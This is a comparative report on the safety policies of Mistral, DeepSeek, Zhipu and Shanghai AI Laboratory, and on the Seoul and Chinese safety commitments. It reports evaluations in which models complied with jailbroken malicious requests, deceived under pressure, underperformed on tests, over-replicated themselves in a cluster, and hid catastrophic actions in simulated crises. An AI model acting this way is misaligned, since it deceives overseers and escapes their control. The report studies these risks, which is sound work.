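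Meta was also behind in chatbots when it released Llama, which seems to support the commercial explanation, but the comparison is imperfect because the first Llama also came largely from Paris. Canada is a cleaner comparison. At a Paris conference in July 2026, Mark Surman, the Canadian president of the software foundation Mozilla, argued that a country can adapt an open model from abroad and make it its own, so foreign suppliers "can't shut the lights off". *Who Controls AI?* (2026) also quotes him saying that Canadians were having exactly the same debate about dependence. The argument appeals to countries that do not own the leading labs, whatever their culture.

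State policy affected Mistral's growth more than its early decisions about safety. Macron promoted the company abroad and French diplomats helped soften the AI Act, but Mistral had already chosen open weights and light moderation. French public bodies account for only about 10% of its software revenue. Mensch told a Californian audience in November 2026 that Macron had been "very helpful", and compared this to the American president's promotion of American technology, but he denied that Mistral was Macron's personal project. The government would probably have backed any strong French lab, including a more cautious one.

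Mensch's disbelief in existential risk is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because LeCun had made much the same case years before Mistral existed. Still, LeCun was then working for a company that also wanted to release its models freely, and Mensch's view has required no sacrifice from Mistral. Anthropic gave up an early lead for its beliefs when it held back Claude in 2022, but Mistral has not yet faced a comparable choice. If it catches up as quickly as Mensch expects, it will have to decide whether to keep giving away a model that customers would pay for and that its own testers might consider dangerous.

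## DeepSeek in Hangzhou

Liang Wenfeng paid for DeepSeek through High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade shares. He grew up in a small city in Guangdong province and studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou before building the fund. High-Flyer began buying AI chips long before it had a language model to train. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) quotes a 2023 interview in which Liang said the fund had gone from one graphics card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. He said many people suspected a hidden business plan, but the main motive was curiosity.

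Those chips became harder to replace in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. In April 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would build large AI models. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said the fund had created a separate company for this work because it had no direct connection with finance. CGTN (2025), the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, dates DeepSeek's founding to May 2023.

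### From one backer to about thirty

Venture capital firms were reluctant to fund DeepSeek at first because they saw little chance of a quick sale or listing, according to the encyclopedia entry *Liang Wenfeng*. High-Flyer supplied the money instead. In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates in full, Liang said he had no plans to raise money because the problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. For three years, DeepSeek therefore had no outside investor who could press it for a product, or for safety promises as Jaan Tallinn had tried to do at DeepMind.

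That changed in 2026, when DeepSeek raised money from outsiders twice.

| | First round (June) | Second round (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), the battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent (10 billion), CATL and its chairman (10 billion) |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
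| Value of the company afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |

The first-round figures come from Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) and China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). DeepSeek has not disclosed the size of the second round, but 杨's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) gives the amount and the state's share, citing The Information. The valuation comes from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), which also reports, based on company records, that the second-round investors together hold 17.3%.

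State investors therefore bought a little under 5% of DeepSeek in the second round. That stake is too small to give the Chinese government formal control, though the government hardly needs shares to influence a company that depends on its permission to operate. Jiang reports that Liang put in so much of his own money to keep steering the company towards AGI. He controls DeepSeek through ordinary ownership, and nothing public suggests that it has a counterpart to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, so its safety policy depends heavily on what he thinks.

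### Graduates of Chinese universities

Liang told 暗涌Waves in 2024 that the team behind DeepSeek-V2, the model that established the company's reputation in the industry, included nobody who had come back from abroad. Most of its members were new graduates of top Chinese universities, doctoral students close to finishing, or people a few years out of university. He looked for passion and curiosity, and said the best Chinese researchers were underrated because few employers gave them hard problems.

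A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution broadly supports him. They traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China, though about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Many came from Tsinghua and Peking University in Beijing, where DeepSeek has an office in addition to its Hangzhou base. Guo Daya, first author on DeepSeek's R1 paper, earned his doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou.

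These researchers worked far from the safety circles of Oxford and Berkeley, but some had encountered safety research in China. Shao Zhihong, who led the work on the training method behind R1, did his doctorate at Tsinghua in the group of Huang Minlie, who also builds safety tests for Chinese chatbots. DeepSeek could have recruited safety researchers from the same universities that supplied its engineers. China had fewer of them than Britain or the United States, and they mostly studied harmful output rather than loss of control.

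### Is openness culture or business?

Liang's reasons for pursuing AGI have little to do with danger or profit. He said in 2023 that anyone looking for a commercial case for basic research probably wouldn't find one. In 2024 he said that AGI was DeepSeek's destination and that he expected it in two, five or ten years, and in any case "in our lifetimes." He also had a national motive. He argued that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions and that it was time for China to contribute some. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions only curiosity about AGI, not safety or the stakes for humanity.

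In the 2024 interview, he also made his best-known remark about openness, that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" in ChinaTalk's translation. Fortune (2025) gives this as "cultural, not just commercial", which leaves more room for a business motive. The Chinese wording is closer to ChinaTalk's version.

Liang used the word "culture" to refer to technologists, who enjoy having others build on their work, and to the kind of company they want to join, not to Chinese culture. He thought the prevailing habit in Chinese business was to copy and sell quickly, and he admired Silicon Valley for daring to try things. By his account, DeepSeek is open despite the business culture around it.

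He gave investors a more commercial explanation in May 2026, during a meeting of nearly four hours. A transcript produced by speech-recognition software leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, but an institutional investor in the company told the newspaper 每日经济新闻 that it was genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*).

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and sell access to them, but Liang said this would hurt DeepSeek's own sales only if it were greedy. If it priced for a hundredfold profit, another company could host the same model, accept a twentyfold profit and undercut it. DeepSeek instead aims for about sixfold, enough to recover the cost of its machines in ten months. Liang said other hosts can't make money at that price. In the full text published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, he guessed that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times higher.

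If he is right, DeepSeek gives up almost nothing by being open, so its openness is weak evidence of idealism. Openness also helps with recruitment, which Ilya Sutskever privately gave as OpenAI's reason for sharing its science in 2016. DeepSeek's low price is better evidence, because Liang told investors that customers would use nearly as much if he doubled it, which means he is giving up revenue. He also said staff cheered when he cut one model's price to a quarter. However, a much higher price might have let other companies compete to host DeepSeek's models, so keeping it low also makes some commercial sense.

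Liang's policy on openness has at least been consistent. In 2024, when an interviewer said OpenAI and Mistral had moved to closed models, he promised not to do the same. Two years later, he told investors at a meeting that the strongest models would be open too because he saw no benefit in closing them, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Unlike Arthur Mensch in Paris, he did not defend openness mainly as a safety measure in either interview or in the leaked meeting.

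### The Chinese turn to open weights

Other Chinese organisations soon joined DeepSeek in releasing powerful models openly, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen that do so. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on Hugging Face from August 2024 to August 2025, just ahead of American developers at 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new models adapted from existing ones and posted there were based on Chinese models.

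Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025, five months after DeepSeek released R1, the search company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family. Licences also loosened. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, had limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, while R1 came out a month later under a licence that allows almost anything.

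National culture can't explain why Baidu opened its models, since Baidu was in the same culture when it kept them closed. Meinhardt and colleagues point to competition, because the success of freely licensed models pressured other developers to match them. They also cite researchers' wish for recognition abroad, and say government support played a substantial but not decisive role. An unknown lab with few chips has the same reason to give models away in Hangzhou as Mistral had in Paris. DeepSeek was releasing open models in 2023, well before R1's success pushed others to follow, so it did more to cause the Chinese shift to open models than to follow it.

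### What the 2023 rules require

Chinese law required every lab with a public chatbot to do some safety work, whatever its founder believed. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal company tools if the public cannot use them.

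A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. It must use lawful training data, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. If the model produces illegal content, the provider has to stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

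A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, and its main thresholds are numerical. The risks include eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as incitement to subversion or separatism, and nine kinds of discrimination. The rest concern business misconduct, infringements of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

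| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions, including some on politics and history | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test prevents a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses all questions on sensitive topics. A national standard with similar requirements replaced the document in November 2025.

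These rules mostly control content that is illegal, offensive or politically unacceptable to the Chinese state. Preventing misuse is a separate problem, because a polite and politically harmless answer might still help somebody make a nerve agent. So is preventing loss of control, since a model could pass every question in the table and still deceive its operators or copy itself to another machine. The 2024 standard instructed developers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and biological weapons, but it set no test for them.

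A filter that blocks instructions for terrorism helps with both content control and misuse prevention, and a company that has built a testing system for the regulator can add new questions to it. But a Chinese lab needs staff to filter text before it can launch a chatbot, so their presence at DeepSeek would be weak evidence of whether Liang fears AGI. The rules also apply to the service, not the weights, so someone who runs R1 on a computer in Berlin has no Chinese provider filtering the answers.

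### The safety tests in *Nature*

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers, a skill it learned mainly by trial and error on questions with checkable answers. The first paper had almost nothing on safety. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* that September, included a long safety report in its supplement after referees asked for more information.

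The researchers ran R1 and several rival models through six publicly available safety tests and one of their own. Their own test had 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of harm in four groups: discrimination, illegal acts, other harmful behaviour and ethical problems. They also asked dangerous questions in 50 languages and used more than 2,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering questions it would normally refuse.

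They judged R1's own safety to be moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It did better with the risk-control system that DeepSeek uses in its service, which compares each conversation with a list of risky keywords and sends any match to a second model for review. Jailbreaks made every model less safe, and the paper warned that open models were especially exposed because people who download them do not get the risk-control system. It also acknowledged that R1's reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable, and that further training could remove its safeguards.

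That report was frank and went well beyond what Chinese law required. But DeepSeek tested R1 for harmful content and misuse, not for whether it would deceive its operators or resist being switched off. DeepSeek's main remedy also protects only its own customers. It advised other companies that host the model to add similar controls, but it can't require them to under an open licence.

Two weeks after the *Nature* paper, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a harsher assessment. It reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models it chose for comparison. The centre is part of a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, and closed American models are easier to protect, but the result is consistent with DeepSeek's own warning about jailbreaks.

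### Safety work that outsiders can't see

The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for "frontier risks" such as self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company had not published the results. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek was studying loss of control without any sign of this work in its public papers.

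The January version of the R1 paper didn't mention safety testing, but the September version included pages of it. That earlier silence is hard to interpret, because some of the work may already have existed in January, or the team may have done it only because the referees asked. Outsiders don't know how many people at DeepSeek work on safety or who could stop a release. This is harder to find out because Liang said in 2024 that the company had no separate departments, so several people could be doing safety work without forming a safety team.

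DeepSeek describes its model designs and training methods in more detail than most American labs do, so the fact that it says little about safety seems to reflect its priorities more than a general habit of secrecy. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek signed a set of Chinese industry safety commitments in December 2024 but did not join the next round in 2025.

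The leaked investor meeting is the best evidence of what Liang himself thinks about. He described progress as a ladder from today's agents to models that keep learning, and then to a "singularity" at which a model can develop its own next version, the process Dario Amodei wants to slow down. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that the dangers of AGI never came up. Investors had come to hear about chips and revenue, so this doesn't prove that he never considers those dangers. He also thought DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the Americans, and a founder in that position may assume that someone else will face the dangers first.

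Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was optimistic about AI but not about its effect on society. He expected it to take over most human work within 20 years and thought companies like DeepSeek should warn people which jobs would disappear first.

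## Zhipu and Shanghai AI Laboratory

DeepSeek has said almost nothing about the dangers of AGI, but some other Chinese labs have addressed them. Zhipu, which grew out of a Tsinghua University research group in Beijing, has helped write rules for deciding when an open-weight model is too dangerous to release. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government founded, tests other developers' models for deception and self-replication. All three labs work under the same national law, so the law cannot explain the difference.

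### From a Tsinghua research group to the stock market

Before Zhipu existed, Tang Jie's group at Tsinghua wrote software that extracts facts from text and links them together. The group was best known for AMiner, a search engine for research papers and the people who write them. Tang and several colleagues started Zhipu in 2019 to turn this work into a business, and Zhang Peng, also from the group, became chief executive. Tang remained a professor and also led work on the Wu Dao language models at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit lab that opened in 2018 with government support. The same people were therefore working in a university, a state-backed institute and a company.

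Zhipu and Tsinghua released an open-weight language model, GLM-130B, in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that Zhipu has worked on its line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry.

Zhipu's early investors were mostly Chinese venture firms and technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. A fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in 2024, and funds owned by several Chinese cities followed over the next year or so. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of accounts from that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues explain what local governments want from such investments. China judges its regional leaders on jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability, and only the last gives them much reason to worry about a dangerous model.

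In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American firms from supplying it with technology. A year later Zhipu went public in Hong Kong and raised about $560 million. Particle.news' *Zhipu Releases Open-Source GLM-5* reports that the shares jumped about 30% after the company launched GLM-5, which gives Zhipu a reason not to delay its next model.

Zhipu has wanted to build AGI for years, but it describes that aim with more patriotism than fear. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which three of its staff helped write, the company says it combines an AGI mission with the ambition to develop large models in China. It then lists its technical firsts and mentions no danger, although the document is about managing risk. This may be partly because of what "AGI" means in China. Graylin found that Chinese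 labs generally define it as a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A founder who thinks of AGI this way is less likely to imagine losing control of it.

### Two weeks' delay for GLM-5.3

Zhipu has been much more specific about hacking. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the parameters of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Zhipu published the parameters later.

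Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. The company advertised a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software. Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also promotes it, and OpenAI's critics made a similar point about GPT-2 in 2019. Still, Zhipu did delay, and Mistral did not take a similar precaution until October.

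The framework that Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, appeared in November. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the parameters to everyone, because the risk is acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages, or only to approved users.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

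Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer of an open model can neither monitor its users nor withdraw it. In their view, developers should try to build the most dangerous version that a well-equipped group could make from an open model before releasing it, and judge the model by that version.

Strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards for two weeks probably achieved little because, according to the framework, a few harmful training examples can undo safety training. Zhipu acknowledged at the launch that it could not control what people did with the parameters. Giving defenders a head start was more useful, since they could find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool.

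The framework adopts red lines for loss of control but does not examine how open release changes that risk, citing a lack of substantial evidence that openness makes it worse. This is debatable, because a company that discovers a model on its own servers is deceiving people can switch it off, but it cannot switch off thousands of copies elsewhere. The framework itself argues for caution about misuse on the grounds that release is irreversible. It also gives the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, a judgement that would carry more weight if Zhipu were not a co-author.

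### Shanghai's red and yellow lines

The Shanghai government opened its AI laboratory in 2020 under Tang Xiaoou, a founder of the facial recognition company SenseTime. Zhou Bowen, a professor at Tsinghua, took over after Tang died in 2023. The lab trains the InternLM language models and maintains OpenCompass, a widely used system for testing models. Public money makes the lab less dependent than Zhipu on selling a chatbot, but it also ties the lab to a government that wants China to develop AI quickly.

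In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Developers following it analyse three things together: where a model will operate, who or what could cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. The framework defines red lines as outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines as early warnings that a model could contribute to one. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one that crosses a red line must not go any further until its developer has reduced the risk.

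The lab published test results alongside the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested 18 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and none crossed a red line.

| Risk area | What the lab tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into practice servers and writing working attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
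| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory procedures; knowledge of hazards and willingness to refuse | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and other models | Most models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow one goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
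| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green in the summary, but yellow in the detailed chapter |
| Collusion | Groups of AI agents committing fraud on a simulated social network | No zone |

The self-replication test shows how much such results depend on the set-up. The researchers put an AI agent in charge of a service on a small computer cluster, then overloaded the service. The agent had a manual and tools for launching copies of itself, so some copying was part of its job. The worrying behaviour was making far more copies than the service needed.

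Bigger models were better at copying themselves. The smallest of three Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba never succeeded, the middle one succeeded 40% of the time and the largest always did. The largest also made too many copies in every trial, and Qwen models typically made more than ten. Claude Sonnet 4 did the job perfectly, with no unnecessary copies, which suggests that safety training can restrain a capable model. Overusing tools an agent has been given still falls far short of escaping its owner's computers.

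The lab's summary puts most models in the green zone on this test, except for some reasoning models, the type that includes DeepSeek's R1. But the detailed chapter puts AI agents as a group in the yellow zone, and its worst performers include a model without special reasoning training. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models were also less likely to make too many copies when they reasoned first; the larger one made too many 80% of the time instead of 100%. The lab based its proposed warning threshold, a safety score of 0.4, on these same experiments and gave no independent reason why that score should mark the start of danger.

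The report is hard to dismiss as propaganda, because in it a state-backed Chinese lab said that Alibaba's models behaved recklessly where an American company's did not. But the 18 models it tested included none of the lab's own and none of Zhipu's. The lab first applied the framework to other developers' models, although developers had written it to assess their own.

The methods were close to those used abroad. AI Frontiers notes that the lab ran some tests with software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark saw the Chinese work converging with British and American evaluations. The lab's updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) covers five of the seven areas and also tests ways of reducing the risks. It includes a new experiment on agents that become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools.

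### The scientists and advisers around both labs

Some of the people behind this work were discussing AGI long before governments held summits on it. In May 2019 BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles with Tsinghua, Peking University and other institutions. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led much of the work. Most of the 15 principles were general statements about fairness, privacy and the public good, but one called for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and another called for developers to avoid a malicious race. The principles were voluntary, but they show that AGI risk was a respectable subject in Beijing the year Zhipu began.

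Andrew Yao gives the network much of its authority. He won the Turing Award while working in the United States, moved to Tsinghua in 2004 and trained many of China's best computer scientists. At the 2024 World AI Conference, he gave a warning about as strong as any from a founder in London or San Francisco, saying that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that draws on dozens of interviews, quotes him as saying, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

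Yao also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists agree joint statements. The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their makers. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, helped organise the early meetings. Through them, the Chinese network had direct contact with the two places where most AI safety researchers outside China worked.

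Another link is Concordia AI, a small organisation with ties to Oxford and Berkeley that calls itself a social enterprise. Its founder, Brian Tse, was previously affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI when it belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. At the Seoul summit, Concordia urged governments to agree international red lines. It played a large part in writing both the Shanghai and Zhipu frameworks, and five of the Zhipu framework's eight contributors work there. The two documents are therefore not independent evidence that Chinese labs reached the same view.

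Tsinghua professors founded Zhipu, and the university's foreign connections made it easy for the company to meet the people organising global safety talks. This probably helped Zhipu become the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. American education influenced Tsinghua from its beginning, and about 80% of the students on one of its best-known master's programmes come from outside China. Xue Lan, who runs that programme, advises the Chinese government on AI and signed two of the first three statements from the dialogues. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, heads a Tsinghua centre that has long discussed military AI with American think tanks.

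But these contacts only gave Zhipu the opportunity to sign at Seoul; they did not convince it that it should. Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua and worked with Tang Jie before founding Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Moonshot did not sign. DeepSeek has also recruited heavily from Tsinghua. Zhipu also had a commercial reason to take part, because it was looking for customers and investors abroad in 2024. Appearing alongside Google and OpenAI would have made it look like a responsible supplier.

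### An institute without staff

Several institutions in this network helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists eight founding members, including Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Supporters present the association as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In its launch document, the association called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

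The association had little capacity to act on this. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. The British institute, by comparison, began with more than 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year. The word order in the association's name also depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

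### Concern or diplomacy?

If the activity is mainly diplomacy, it should produce more statements abroad than restrictions at home. The association fits that description because it represents China in international talks but has no power over Chinese developers. Openness about safety also helps a country whose companies want foreigners to adopt their models. Fu Ying used an article about the association's launch to defend open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio's warnings.

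If the concern is real, researchers should be studying dangers that embarrass Chinese companies or have no immediate commercial use, and many are. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier Concordia survey, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over six months. In 2025, Xu Wei, a colleague of Yao's, helped test 12 language models as agents in simulated crises. Many of the models took catastrophic actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to hide them. This research began well before the association existed, and a government that only wanted a seat at foreign summits would not have needed the research.

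Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts seem genuinely worried, while the government probably backs them mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. This is more convincing than either explanation alone. Yao gave his warning at a Chinese conference, so it was aimed at least partly at a domestic audience, and Zeng Yi had worked on the subject since at least 2019. But officials can support an institution for different reasons than the scientists who ask for it.

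The companies' conduct gives less support to the view that the safety commitments were sincere. Graylin left the 2026 conference thinking that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance and give little priority to loss of control. Several people told him that American chip restrictions leave labs with too little computing power for safety tests. Such tests do use computing power, but companies that want the restrictions lifted also have a motive to make this argument. Zhipu's short delay went beyond compliance, but it concerned hacking, where the danger was immediate and the publicity was good.

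Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more impressed and thought Chinese institutions had moved well beyond content control. He heard a leading safety researcher joke that President Xi Jinping's remarks on safety "could have been written by me." The two accounts are compatible because they mostly describe different people. Shanghai AI Laboratory can study deception for its own sake, while a company with shareholders has to decide whether to stop a release because of the results.

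For now, the people who take the risks most seriously cannot make that decision for anyone else. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can require Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu to give it access to a model before launch. The lab would also be an awkward regulator, since it builds competing models and depends on government support. Britain's institute has often relied on voluntary access too, but it doesn't build models that compete with the ones it tests.

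### The position in late 2026

The scientists have gained some formal influence this year. In March, China's main standards body for AI safety created a dedicated working group and made Zhou Bowen its chair. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou called at the group's first meeting for preparation against frontier risks. The standards the group planned for 2026 mostly covered more immediate matters, such as data protection, chatbots that imitate people, and agents.

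State testing also covers less in practice than its stated scope. In February a think tank under the industry ministry added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises an earlier report from a state-affiliated think tank, which ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. That judgement about timing is defensible, but it gives little reason to treat the research Yao wants as urgent.

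Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its survey of Chinese AI safety in July. Its monitoring of individual models suggests that risks are growing faster than safeguards. According to Concordia's *AI Safety in China*, protections against misuse improved in the first quarter, while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks in September, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has since set up a safety department.

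In October the government also introduced export controls on AI, though Concordia did not expect them to end open-weight releases. The controls could be meant to keep dangerous models from spreading or, equally, to protect Chinese technology from competitors. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists after Xi's speech in July, had already raised this uncertainty when the restrictions were only rumoured. The motive should become clearer from which model Beijing holds back first and whether Chinese companies may still use it at home.

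## The same promises signed in all four places

On 21 May 2024, during an international summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to a single set of safety commitments. Google's signature covered DeepMind in London. OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, Mistral in Paris and Zhipu in Beijing also signed. Because they all agreed to the same text, differences in how they kept their promises must have other causes.

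### What the companies promised

The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out four main steps:

1. Assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company chose them.
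3. Describe in advance which safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Do not develop or release a model at all if no safeguard can do so.

The companies also promised to give staff the responsibility and resources for this work, to report on it publicly, and to explain what part outsiders played.

The fourth step is the most demanding, because it could keep a product off the market. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking the promise. Signatories could also change their approach if they published their reasons, so a company could loosen its framework without clearly breaking the promise.

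The text refers to location only through each company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Where appropriate, that government can evaluate models, advise on thresholds and receive details that the company does not publish. DeepMind's home government was the US government, because Google is based in California.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others. The UK government added more signatories in February 2025, and by that spring Concordia AI counted three Chinese ones, none of them DeepSeek.

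### China's own version

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate text called the AI Safety Commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu. An industry alliance organised the signing with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Singer found that parts of the wording were identical to the Seoul text and concluded that the Chinese drafters had probably used it as a model.

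| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Assess risks throughout a model's life; test it by attacking it | Identify and reduce risks throughout development; test it by attacking it |
| Red lines | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No matching pledge |
| Stopping | Do not develop or release a model that cannot stay below them | No matching pledge |
| Staff | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Fund dedicated safety teams |
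| Security | Protect unreleased model parameters from theft | Protect data, software and hardware; take suitable precautions with open-source releases |
| Openness | Report publicly, and share more with home governments | Increase transparency and allow outside oversight |
| Research | Give priority to risks to society | Study frontier safety, especially for AI agents and robots |
| Follow-up | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Send details to CAICT by 15 March 2025 |

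The Chinese signatories thus promised to look for dangers without saying which ones would make them stop. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines would have looked too restrictive. That may explain why they were left out in 2024, but red lines were evidently not taboo in China, because the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own seven months later.

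The Chinese text was more specific about staff. DeepSeek promised to fund a dedicated safety team, which the Seoul commitments didn't require, but outsiders still don't know whether it has one. CAICT asked companies to describe their safety teams and test data, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. An idea that began in Berkeley and San Francisco had therefore reached Chinese industry policy within about 18 months, even though few of the Chinese companies involved had any link to the Bay Area's safety community.

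Ministry backing also gives the Chinese promises more weight than their voluntary status suggests. According to Singer, the same alliance's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association issued a revised version with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. More than one company was missing, but AI Frontiers names only DeepSeek. The revision did not make up for Chinese companies' failure to keep the promises they made at Seoul, which AI Frontiers reported later in 2025 that none of them had fulfilled.

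### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before they signed at Seoul, so the main promise was already familiar to them. Meta and xAI published theirs within days of the Paris deadline.

| Company | First framework | Important revision | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | February 2026 | Stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, and regular risk reports; no longer a promise to pause alone |
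| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | Safeguards before release once a model reaches a "high" level of dangerous ability; leaders can overrule the internal safety group |
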